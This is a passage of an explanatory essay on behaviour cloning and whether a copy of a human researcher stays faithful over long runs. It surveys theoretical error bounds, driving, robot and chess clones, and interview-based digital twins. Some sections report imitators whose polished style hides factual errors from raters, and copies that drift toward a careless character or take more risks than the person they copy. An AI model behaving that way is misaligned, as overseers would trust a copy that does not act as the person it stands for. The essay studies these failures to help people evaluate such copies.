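where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's own random choices affect the total payoff. It is never more than R², so with a fixed total payoff the length of the run still drops out. The price is that the loss now falls with the square root of n, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

With a payoff at every decision, R can be as large as T, and the loss is of order T/√n. To keep the total loss fixed as T grows, the laboratory must increase the number of demonstrations as T². Foster and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable in general, even if the model has only two rules to choose between and can ask the demonstrator questions. If no single choice can change the later payoff by more than a fixed amount, the number of demonstrations only needs to grow in proportion to T.

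A loss of T/√n is the same fraction of the payoff however long the run is. A laboratory that only wants its copy to be 99% as productive as Joe therefore doesn't need more demonstrations for a longer run, though each of them has to be longer. The number of demonstrations has to grow with the square of the run's length only if the total loss must stay fixed, which matters when the losses are things like leaked secrets.

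Errors in the record make the problem worse. Foster and colleagues published the results above in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), a direct reply, studies learners that receive noisy answers from the demonstrator. In one of its examples, Joe would always choose action 0, and the copy chooses action 1 with a tiny probability. If the record is clean, a single 1 distinguishes the copy from Joe. But if some of Joe's answers were already wrongly recorded as 1, a few more 1s are hard to notice. For the same visible difference between the copy and the record, the true difference between the copy and Joe can then grow with the square root of T.

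### From stick figures to brackets

Foster and colleagues tested their theory on tasks whose length they could change. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure has to walk to the right by moving its joints. BeamRider is an Atari shooting game. In both, the demonstrator was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. They recorded it for runs of 50 to 500 steps, trained a second network of the same design from scratch on the recordings, and scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's average stayed at 1.

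The copy's loss hardly depended on the length of the run in Walker2d, and in BeamRider the copy did slightly better on longer runs. Foster and colleagues suspect this is because a longer run contains more examples to learn from, which makes sense if the same rule applies throughout.

The result was less favourable in two other tasks. In one, a small language model had to complete a string of brackets so that every open bracket closed in the right order. For the same number of demonstrations, the copy's loss rose with the length of the string. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator's rule, which had to be more complicated for longer strings. A rough measure of the complexity of the demonstrator's network also increased. The effect was milder in the other task, a simple driving game.

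I don't think the first two results tell us much about Joe. At one decision a minute, 500 steps take a little over eight hours. The copies had the same design as their demonstrators, so they could certainly represent the right rule. Walking at step 400 is also much like walking at step 40. Joe's research looks more like the brackets, because he has to remember more as he works. He has to keep track of what he has promised, which lemmas are still open and why he dropped an approach years ago.

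A laboratory that can only test its copy on recordings may still be able to estimate how well the copy will act on its own. In the Walker2d experiments, the logarithmic loss on unseen recordings was a good guide to this, and the squared error was less reliable. This might not hold for every machine. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses cloned robots whose actions pass through a low-level controller. The controller's settings can amplify or damp the same copying errors, so a laboratory that chooses settings by comparing prediction losses can choose the wrong ones.

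### Actions on a continuous scale

So far we have considered actions the copy can match exactly, such as typing a word or making a chess move. But when Joe steers, the copy may come within a thousandth of a degree of his steering angle and still practically never match it exactly. If we count every mismatch as an error, the copy's error rate is 100%, and the earlier bounds are useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that copying errors can grow exponentially even under conditions that look harmless. The demonstrator isn't random and reacts smoothly to changes, and the system is stable, so the effects of a small push die away exponentially fast. They still construct problems where copying errors of size e in training lead to a loss of at least about 1.05ᵀ × e over T steps in use, until the loss reaches a ceiling.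 An error that grows by 5% per step doubles about every 14 steps and is 39 billion times as large after 500 steps.

The construction uses two possible worlds, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps their own world stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which world the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would be a poor imitation of either demonstrator. Any smooth rule the learner uses to imitate them will destabilise one of the worlds, where its small errors then compound. In a simulation of such a system, a controller that did nothing eventually did better than all the trained copies.

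The result applies to any method that learns only from recordings, but exponential error growth can sometimes be avoided. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the copy reacts smoothly to the current state alone, and that any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. Their construction fails without any one of these restrictions. Robot engineers already drop one of them when they let a model commit to several actions at a time, a practice called action chunking. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations vary enough to show how the demonstrator handles nearby states, and if the demonstrator keeps the system stable. But if the system is unstable by itself, errors in some problems grow exponentially under every method that learns only from recordings.

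*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) links the benefit of chunking to slower error growth. A copy that reacts only to the current state can multiply its error by 2ᵀ over T steps. If it fits the demonstrator well over chunks of k actions, the bound drops to roughly (k + 1) to the power T/k. For chunks of ten, that is about 1.27ᵀ, still exponential but much slower. A copy that chooses one action at a time from an older state gets the same improvement, so the benefit seems to come from predicting from the past rather than committing to a plan.

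Rounding actions to a fixed list makes exact matches possible again but introduces a rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that, in general, the total loss can't be expected to grow more slowly than T times the sum of the rounding error and the error from limited data. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that in the problems they study, the rounding error can also compound exponentially.

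A copy of Joe that works at a keyboard falls in the safer category, because Simchowitz and colleagues count words and lines of a proof as discrete actions. A copy with a robot body wouldn't, and a brain emulation that has to reproduce continuous electrical activity might not either, although brains already tolerate a lot of noise.

### An error budget for 1,000 years

To work out how accurate the keyboard copy would have to be, consider a run of 1,000 subjective years. At 350,000 decisions a year, T = 3.5 × 10⁸. Suppose the laboratory wants a very strong guarantee that the probability of anything that could happen in the run, such as the copy giving up research before year 200, is within 0.1 of what it would be for the real Joe, if he could live that long.

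Statisticians measure the gap between two ways of choosing with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. For a single decision it is the average of

ln(Joe's probability for the action / the copy's probability for it)

over the actions Joe might take. It is zero if the copy's probabilities are exactly right. It is also the part of the logarithmic loss that better copying could remove, since the rest comes from Joe's own unpredictability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

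The probability of a complete run is the product of the probabilities of Joe's choices and the world's responses. The world responds to the copy just as it would to Joe, so its part cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. The KL of the whole run is therefore the sum of the average KLs at each decision along Joe's path. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability can differ by more than √(KL/2). To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1, the KL of the whole run can be at most 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 nats, which is an average of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ nats for each of 3.5 × 10⁸ decisions.

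| Subjective length of run | Decisions | KL allowed per decision | Error allowed on a fifty-fifty choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 960 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ nats | 0.3 percentage points |
| 1 year | 350,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ nats | 0.02 percentage points |
| 30 years | 10.5 million | 2 × 10⁻⁹ nats | 0.003 percentage points |
| 1,000 years | 350 million | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ nats | 0.0005 percentage points |

The last column assumes that every decision is a toss-up for Joe. If he is certain every time, the KL almost equals the copy's chance of a slip, and the 1,000-year budget allows one slip per 50,000 years.

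Meeting the budget is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. If Joe is always certain, we can calculate the chance of any slip directly, and a rate of one slip per 9,500 years is low enough. The guarantee is also stricter than anyone needs. Suppose all of Joe's decisions are between tea and coffee, and the copy picks coffee 50.01% of the time instead of 50%. After 1,000 years a statistician could tell the two apart quite reliably by counting cups, so the copy would fail the test over a difference that doesn't matter to anyone. Only a much smaller set of events matters, and a copy with far larger errors might still do fine on those. But the laboratory would have to know which errors are harmless, and after a few centuries of research that may be hard to judge.

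A longer run also requires a longer recording of the human. Suppose the model has exactly the right form and only k unknown numbers to estimate. By a standard approximation, a record of m decisions leaves an average KL of about k/(2m) per decision, as long as the run's situations resemble those in the record. To stay within the budget of 0.02 nats over T decisions, m has to be about 25 × k × T. Even with one unknown number, the record has to be 25 times as long as the run, so five years of recording Joe from morning to night would cover a run of about ten weeks. With 1,000 unknown numbers, the same recording would cover a little over an hour.

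### Nobody has lived the demonstration

This is consistent with the bound of Foster and colleagues, in which T doesn't appear, because 25 × k × T decisions make up 25 × k complete runs of length T. If we count runs instead of decisions, the amount of data needed here doesn't depend on T either. The horizon-free theorem depends on counting this way, since its n is the number of complete demonstrations, each as long as the run the copy will make. A computer can record 14,000 walks of 500 steps in an afternoon. But there are no recorded human lives of 1,000 years, so for a run of that length n is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

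The laboratory could use many shorter records instead. If Joe follows one unchanging rule, thousands of separate weeks should work as well as one long life, provided the records cover the situations that come up in the run. Suppose no kind of situation is more than C times as common in the run as in the records. The average KL per decision in the run is then at most C times its average in the records. If the copy spends all its time cut off from the world, and Joe spent 1% of his recorded time like that, C is at least 100 and the budget shrinks from 6 × 10⁻¹¹ to 6 × 10⁻¹³ nats or less. If some situation in the run never appears in the records, C is infinite.

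It is hard to satisfy both requirements at once. We can always describe Joe as following one unchanging rule if his "situation" includes everything that has ever happened to him. But then every situation in year 600 is new, because no record contains a past of 600 years. If we instead define the situation more narrowly, say as what is on his screen plus his notes from the last month, the records cover much more of the run. But the rule may then change over time, because Joe might respond differently to the same screen and notes at 45 than he did at 40.

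The laboratory would need a summary of Joe's past that is short enough for the records to cover and complete enough to determine how he acts. The stick figure in Walker2d has such a summary, consisting of 17 numbers. Nobody knows what such a summary would contain for a person, but it would have to include anything Joe learns during the run.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) studies the trade-off for AI agents that work at a computer's command line. It gives a bound for training on demonstrations that stop before the task ends. Stopping early introduces a bias because the learner misses the teacher's later behaviour, but longer demonstrations make it harder to estimate the rule accurately. Shorter demonstrations therefore have the better guarantee when the later behaviour adds little. In the experiments, performance improved as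 demonstrations got longer, with diminishing gains. Researchers in this setting can check what an early cut left out by letting the teacher finish the task, but nobody can do this for Joe's year 600.

Recordings of older people could cover a few more decades of the run, but only if Joe would come to behave as they do at their age. The laboratory could at least test whether Joe's own rule stays the same by training on his first four years and predicting the fifth. If the copy predicts the fifth year less accurately than held-out moments from the first four, either Joe or his circumstances have changed. If it predicts both equally well, that is decent evidence that the rule will hold for a run of some months, maybe a few years. But suppose Joe makes a daily choice between two options that are now equally likely, and each year he becomes 0.1 percentage points more likely to take the first. That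 change is far too small to detect in the roughly 1,800 choices he makes over five years, but after 500 years he would take the first option every time.

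## What cloning humans has achieved in practice

The bounds in the last section allow both a copy that stays close to Joe for years and one that fails within a day. Experiments can narrow this range a little. Researchers have cloned drivers, game players and survey respondents, and engineers clone the people who operate robots by hand. In some of the best-known experiments the demonstrator was a program, because a program can easily demonstrate for hundreds of hours.

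### A car that stops and stays stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained clones to drive through a simulated town. Each clone received a camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction, such as "take the next right". The demonstrator was a script that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. They recorded more than 400 hours of its driving, kept 100, and trained most of their clones on 10. A trip succeeded if the clone arrived in time without a serious collision.

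In the town where the script had driven, the best clone completed 97% of its trips on empty streets, 83% in ordinary traffic and 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, the figures were 90%, 56% and 24%. The script was built never to crash, so the clone copied it poorly in dense traffic, even on familiar streets.

Recording the script for longer didn't reliably help. In most conditions, 10 hours of demonstrations gave better results than 50 or 100. Codevilla and colleagues blame a lack of variety, since most driving consists of a few simple behaviours and the extra hours mostly repeated them. They also found that two clones trained on the same data could behave quite differently depending on the random starting point of training. One ran into other cars more often, while another tended to stop when nothing was in the way. If this carries over to cloning people, a laboratory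 could train two copies on the same five years of data from Joe and get one that is rasher than the other.

The most instructive failure was the so-called inertia problem. In the recordings, a car stopped at a red light is nearly always still stopped a moment later. The clone learned from this not to accelerate at low speed, so it sometimes stopped and never set off again. This failure became more common with more training data. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

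### Braking because the brake light is on

The inertia problem is a case of *causal confusion*, in which a clone relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions but doesn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains it with the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the driver brakes for three seconds. The brake light on the dashboard is already on in almost every recorded frame that shows braking. The rule "brake when the light is on" therefore predicts the driver very well, and it is much easier for a clone to learn than recognising a pedestrian. But on the road, the light only comes on if the clone brakes first, so when a pedestrian steps out, the light is off and the clone drives on. If the engineers cover the dashboard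 in the training images, the clone has to predict braking some other way, and it may learn to look for pedestrians.

Testing the clone on recordings it hasn't seen wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking also occur together in those recordings. De Haan and colleagues showed this with several simple control tasks and video games. In the game Pong, for example, they displayed the player's previous action as a small number on the screen. Clones given the number predicted unseen demonstrations better than clones without it, but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by another group that compared clones with and without information about the car's recent path. The clone given this information predicted the demonstrator better, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions on average.

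A clone that knows its own recent actions can often score well by repeating the last one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread. For example, a steering wheel is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second ago, so a clone that never moves the wheel looks accurate until the road bends.

de Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that treats each possible set of causes as a hypothesis. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off. Then they find situations in which different subsets lead to different actions, and ask the demonstrator what to do there. If nobody can ask the demonstrator, they let the clone act on different subsets and see which one earns the most reward. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, though, and in their tests they had added the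 misleading input themselves. Joe's notebook doesn't come with a list of separate inputs, and the number of things in it that could mislead a copy is enormous.

Suppose Joe keeps a file of corrections. When he finds a mistake, he opens the file and keeps looking for related ones while it is open. A copy of Joe might learn to look for mistakes only when the file is open. Tested on Joe's record, it would seem as careful as he is, but it might never open the file when it runs on its own.

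### Robots with unlimited demonstrations

Park and Levine (2026) write in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that cloning has since become the main method for large-scale robot control. Roboticists report a lot of odd behaviour from their clones, and it has been hard to tell how much of it comes from having too few demonstrations. So Park and Levine built a simulator with 28 robot-arm tasks and a scripted demonstrator that moves somewhat like a person. The demonstrator moves smoothly, varies its approach, and sometimes makes a mistake and recovers. It can produce fresh demonstrations for as long as training lasts, so a shortage of data can't explain a failure.

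Even so, on two basic tasks, a clone that chose one action at a time from the current state failed almost completely, while one that committed to 25 actions at a time did well. Adding the recent past to the clone's input made it fit the demonstrations better but perform worse, as in the driving experiment. Park and Levine aren't sure why. The clone may be repeating its last action, or a clone with more input may simply be easier to push into unfamiliar situations.

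In another test, they gave four clones the same information but changed the scale of some of the numbers, for instance by multiplying an object's coordinates by ten. The clones' errors on the demonstrations were almost identical, but their success rates differed substantially. Comparing a clone's actions with what the script would have done, in situations the clone had reached by itself, predicted success better.

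This makes the Walker2d result in the previous section less reassuring. There, the copy's prediction loss on unseen recordings was a good guide to how well it would walk. In Park and Levine's tasks, a laboratory that used prediction error to choose among clones could easily have picked a bad one. The better test needs a demonstrator who can answer questions about the clone's situations, which is easy with a script but takes up a lot of Joe's time. Park and Levine also warn that their script resembles human operators only in some respects, so we can't infer from these results exactly what would happen with human data.

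### Chess players, one move at a time

Chess has a huge record of real people making decisions, which the driving and robot experiments lack. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used games from the website Lichess to train nine versions of a program called Maia, each on 12 million games between players of similar strength. Each version was trained to predict the move a human of that strength would make, even if it was a bad one.

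At its best, each version of Maia chose the human's move about 51% to 53% of the time. Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, reached at most 41%, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself, reached 46%. Unlike the other programs, each version of Maia was most accurate at predicting players near its own level. Letting Maia look ahead through possible continuations, as strong chess programs do, made its predictions worse.

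When a copy matches 53% of a player's moves, some of the other 47% may still be moves the player might have chosen. If someone would choose one move 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, a perfect copy that draws from the same probabilities would match them only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from errors in the copy, one would have to show people the same positions again and see how often they repeat their moves. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) similarly criticises move matching for missing the natural variation in what people do.

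Maia was also worse at predicting bad moves than good ones. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a successor that covers all skill levels with one network, found the same for every version it tested and suggests that bad moves are more random. Telling Maia the last twelve moves improved its accuracy by about three percentage points. However, the test only used positions that humans had reached, and the driving clone with extra history also did well on that kind of test, so the improvement is weak evidence against the trouble with history in driving and robotics.

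Go and the video game StarCraft II provide less information about fidelity, since Google DeepMind used imitation there mainly as a first step. AlphaGo started from a network trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, which chose the human's move 57% of the time. AlphaStar played StarCraft better than roughly 84% of human players after learning from human replays alone. DeepMind then made both programs far stronger with reinforcement learning. It penalized AlphaStar for straying too far from what it had learned from the replays, but the goal was still to win games rather than to copy any particular player.

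### When the copy plays better than the original

*Performance* is how well a clone does the task, and *fidelity* is how closely it does what the demonstrator would have done. A clone that beats its demonstrators succeeds if the aim is to win games, but it fails as a copy, as does the car that never restarts. The case for trusting Joe's copy depends on fidelity.

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small language models on the written moves of Lichess chess games and produced clones that outplay their demonstrators. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both models played at a level of about 1500.

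They did so only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely actions. At temperature τ, the program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.1, a move with a probability of 60% against a single alternative of 40% gets

0.6¹⁰ / (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 98%

Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Weak players often find reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, but they blunder in different ways. The model learns the mixture of their habits, and a low temperature keeps the moves most of them would favour and removes most individual blunders. They prove that in their simplified setting a model at temperature τ = 1 can't beat its best demonstrator, because it only averages what the demonstrators do. The vote also needs variety among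 the players. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't get beyond 1500, which Zhang and colleagues connect with less diverse data.

The same could happen with a single demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues prove that if one expert is right except for random slips, a clone at a low enough temperature does better than the expert. This would be welcome in Joe's arithmetic. But suppose Joe goes ahead with a certain kind of risky experiment six times out of ten and otherwise waits. At a temperature of 0.1, his copy goes ahead 98 times out of 100. The copy hasn't learned anything false about Joe, and each of its decisions is one he might have made, but over many decisions it takes noticeably more risks than he does. A laboratory that lowers the temperature to get better proofs would have to check how this changes the copy's other decisions.

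### Good style and bad facts

People can also mistake a poor copy for a good one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained smaller language models to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of its output. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers as equal or better.

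On tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, however, broad imitation closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, and on some tests more imitation data made the models worse. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and crowd workers without expert knowledge often missed the models' mistakes. Narrow imitation worked much better. A model trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one kind of factual question came close to ChatGPT on that kind of question.

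These were small models by today's standards, and Gudibande and colleagues concluded that starting from a more capable model helps more than collecting more imitation data. Their warning about judges is less likely to become outdated as models improve. Joe's colleagues might recognise his jokes and his way of structuring an argument in the copy's work, and conclude that the copy also has his judgement. To test this, they would need questions where Joe's judgement makes a difference and somebody can check the answer.

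Much of the training for software agents also involves one AI model learning from the recorded work of a stronger one. Much less published evidence exists on cloning a particular programmer, or any other professional, from a long record of their work.

### Copying one person instead of a typical one

Most of the chess programs above copy an average of many players. Attempts to copy a single player show how much of a clone's accuracy comes from that average. According to *Matilda* (2026), earlier researchers who adapted Maia to individual players improved move matching by four to five percentage points, but needed at least 5,000 games from each player. With about 1,000 games, the unadapted Maia was often the better predictor. A newer method, Maia4All, starts from players with a similar style and can adapt to a new player with as few as 20 games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) explains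 that this kind of adaptation is possible because Maia-2 already represents how players of different strengths behave, so training can adjust that representation to one person instead of starting from nothing.

Players' styles differ enough that programs can identify a player from their games with high accuracy. But when a copy of Joe makes the move Joe would make, most people of his strength would usually make it too. The same is true of people's opinions.

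The largest interview-based study of this kind is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family), took a personality test, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again, which shows how consistent people's own answers are. The researchers gave a language model different information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

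| How the answer was chosen | Agreement with the person's first answers on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
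| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a copy's accuracy by the person's own consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% figure the original version of this study became known for was such a ratio, not the share of questions on which the copies gave the same answer as the person. On the current numbers, the model with the interview and survey answers gets 72.8 / 79.5 = 92%. This is less close to a perfect copy than it sounds, because giving everybody the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the person, gets 75% on this measure. A fairer summary might be that the copy covers about two thirds of the distance between the common answer and the person's own consistency.

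The copies did well on personality tests, where their scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the participants' own, against 0.95 when the participants took the test again. They did badly on economic games, in which people make choices such as how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger. The copies' predictions of these choices were no closer than if Park and colleagues had predicted the average choice for everyone. More information about a person didn't improve the predictions, and on some measures it made them worse. Compared with real people, the copies tended to make choices closer to the ones that earn the most money.

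This is probably the most worrying result in the study for the laboratory, which wants Joe because of what he does when something is at stake. An interview mostly records what he says about himself. Park and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that interviews may capture people's expressed values but not how those values turn into behaviour. Five years of recorded actions would be much better evidence than a two-hour interview, but only if Joe faced real temptations during that time.

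### Digital twins and Centaur

A second group of studies uses *digital twins*, language models that receive a person's past survey answers and predict new ones. Many of these studies use data from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions in four rounds, including personality tests, reasoning problems and classic experiments on decision-making. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the first twins were about 72% accurate, which is 88% of the rate at which participants repeated their own earlier answers.

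How good this is depends on the measure. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins from this dataset with their human originals in 19 new studies. To score the twins, it divides the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracts the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, a twin that answers 3 when the person answered 4 scores 75%. A twin that always answers 3 scores at least 50%, even with no information about the person. The study therefore also looks at whether twins capture the differences between people.

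Digital twins can predict the average effect correctly while getting every individual wrong. Suppose half the participants save more when they read a warning and the other half save less. If the twins swap the two halves, the average effect is still correct, but every individual prediction is wrong. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) uses twelve experiments from Twin-2K-500, including one on the sunk cost fallacy, to check both the average effect and how much each twin's answers reveal about the person it copies. The average may be enough for a market researcher, but it is almost irrelevant to a laboratory trying to copy one particular person.

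In the interview study, too, the copies predicted the direction of effects better than their size. Participants and copies took part in five published experiments. The copies with the most information mostly ranked the effects correctly from smallest to largest, but exaggerated them by a median factor of nearly five. With only five experiments, it's hard to know how general this is.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a large language model trained on over 10 million choices made by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Its developers wanted a single model that predicts human behaviour across many kinds of task, instead of a separate theory for each. Centaur models people in general, so Joe would be only one participant among many.

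*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism that produces it. It calls this a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition" and argues that the same method would fit almost any data with regular patterns, human or not. The missing mechanism is acceptable if the model only has to predict behaviour in familiar experiments. But a copy that has to work in situations no participant ever faced will predict well only to the extent that it resembles whatever goes on in the person's head. Good scores on familiar tasks provide little evidence of that resemblance.

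### Two weeks, and at most a few months

All of these studies cover short periods. In the interview study, Park and colleagues questioned people again after two weeks. They also compared the copies with this second set of answers, and the methods ranked in the same order, so the copies, as expected, weren't noticeably out of date. A 40-year career is about 1,000 times as long as that two-week gap, and the thousand-year run is about 26,000 times as long.

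The chess players have the longest individual records here. If a game takes ten minutes, 5,000 games take about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work, which is about 1% of a 40-year career. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes the latest version of Maia, uses games from January 2023 to July 2025, but these come from the whole population of players, and the program doesn't follow any one player through that period. A chess copy also starts afresh with every game, so nothing it did in earlier games affects the current one.

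Chess could provide an easy test of how quickly a copy goes out of date, because many people have played on the same website for years and their games are still there. Researchers could train a copy on a player's first year, then see how well it predicts the same player's moves two, five and eight years later. Testing opinions would take longer, because researchers would have to question the 1,052 interviewed people again in 2034, but it would tell us more about somebody like Joe.

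AI agents now complete some tasks that take skilled people many hours, but the leading systems of 2026 aren't trained by imitation alone. They first learn to predict text that people wrote, and then their developers train them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards finishing a task whether or not a person would have done it that way. Their results on long tasks therefore don't show how long a system trained only to imitate would keep going, or whether it would still act like a person by the end.

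The later training may even make these models worse copies. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that in several families of models tested on Psych-201, a benchmark of human behaviour, the training developers add after the text-prediction stage consistently made the models less like people. Describing a particular person to an ordinary chat model didn't improve its predictions of that person's answers on this benchmark. In the interview study, such descriptions did improve predictions of opinions, but not of choices about money. A laboratory that starts from the most capable model may therefore have to undo some of that model's training to get a good copy of Joe.

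## What an imitator infers from its own lengthening record

A copy of a chess player starts every game with a fresh board, but a copy of Joe that spends years on one problem keeps going back to its notes, and before long it has written nearly all of them itself. A false lemma in those notes can lead the copy into situations the real Joe never met. Less obviously, the notes are also evidence about whose actions the copy is predicting, because an imitator predicts the next action from everything in its input, including its own past actions.

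### Ten odd acts

A large language model learns from the writing of millions of people. Even a model trained only on Joe's record has data about other people, such as the colleagues who send him drafts. Suppose the copy starts with a 99% probability that the person acting is Joe and a 1% probability that it is somebody else, such as a more careless researcher. A good predictor behaves roughly as if it kept track of these probabilities, although no engineer enters them and they needn't appear anywhere in the network.

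Now the copy does something slightly odd, like skipping a check. By Bayes' rule,

new odds on the other character = old odds × (probability of the act for the other character / probability of the act for Joe)

If the act is twice as likely for the careless researcher as for Joe, it doubles the odds in favor of the careless researcher. Those odds start at 1 to 99. The probability rises to 24% after five such acts and 56% after seven. After ten, the odds are 1,024 to 99, a probability of 91%, and from then on the copy mostly does what the careless researcher would do.

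Ordinary acts shift the odds back toward Joe. Suppose Joe acts oddly in 1% of his decisions and the careless researcher in 2%. Each ordinary act multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.99, and if the ten odd acts are spread over 1,000 decisions, the other 990 more than cancel them. So the odd acts make the careless researcher more likely only if they come close together or keep coming up more often than they would with Joe.

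### Why an exact predictor wouldn't snowball

One might expect each odd act to make the next more likely until nothing of Joe is left. For an ideal predictor this is wrong. Suppose the copy is an exact Bayesian mixture, meaning that its probability for each action is the average of Joe's and the other character's, weighted by how likely each of them currently is. Suppose also that it draws its actions from exactly those probabilities. Then the probability of any complete run, given how the world responds, multiplies out to

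0.99 × P(run if Joe acts throughout) + 0.01 × P(run if the other character acts throughout)

The laboratory would get the same distribution of runs by picking one of the two characters at random beforehand, with a 1% chance of picking the careless researcher, and letting that one act to the end. If the two really differ, a long enough record shows which one is acting, so the copy settles on one. It settles on the careless researcher in 1% of runs, however long the runs are.

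We can check this for a single decision. An odd act raises the probability of the other character from 1% to 1.98%, and an ordinary act lowers it to 0.99%. Odd acts happen about 1% of the time, and the average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly 1%.

The argument requires the copy to act with the same probabilities it uses to interpret its record, but real copies aren't exact. Suppose a small fault makes the copy act oddly 1.5% of the time, while it still reads the record as if Joe's rate were 1%. The faulty rate is above this example's break-even rate of about 1.44%, so the evidence now favours the careless researcher on average. The probability the copy gives to the careless researcher would take about 17,000 decisions to rise from 1% to 91%, or 18 days at one decision per waking minute. The rise should be somewhat faster than that, because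 the copy acts more and more like the careless researcher along the way. If the fault persists, nearly every run ends with the wrong character, instead of one in 100.

A laboratory might try to prevent this by running the copy at a low temperature, so that it favours its most likely actions. That could remove all odd acts, but Joe does sometimes act oddly. A thousand decisions without an odd act are about 23,000 times as likely from a character who never acts oddly as from Joe. If the copy initially assigns a 1% probability to such a character, perhaps a machine, it assigns more than 99% by the end of the second day.

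### The prize and the frog

Even an exact predictor can draw false conclusions from its own actions if the demonstrator knew something it doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls these conclusions self-delusions and explains them with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the expert demonstrator where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model trained only on records of which box was opened and what it held learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize.

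This is correct as a prediction about the expert. But suppose the model has to choose a box itself and, with no information about where the prize is, picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice as evidence, as it would the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize there, when the real chance is one half.

With repeated choices, the mistake can be permanent. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. A model of this expert played three runs of 20 rounds. In one run it found the best machine. In another it played one of the worse machines in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times.

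Losing could not have corrected the model's belief about which machine is best. Each time the model plays a machine, it takes its own choice as evidence that the machine is the best. This multiplies the odds in favor of that machine over any one of the others by six, because the expert would play the best machine six times as often as each of the others. A loss divides those odds by only three, so they double after every round the model plays and loses.

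Suppose a colleague tells Joe over lunch that an approach is hopeless, and he drops it that afternoon. The laboratory records his desk but not the lunch, so the record omits his reason but shows that the approaches he drops nearly always turn out to be bad. If the copy then drops an approach more or less at random, it can treat its own decision as evidence that the approach was bad. After 30 subjective years, it may be avoiding dozens of promising ideas that nobody had a reason to reject.

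Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the model's actions as *interventions*. The model then infers nothing about the hidden fact from its own choice of action and learns only from what happens next. In the slot machine game, all three runs with this rule ended up mostly playing the best machine.

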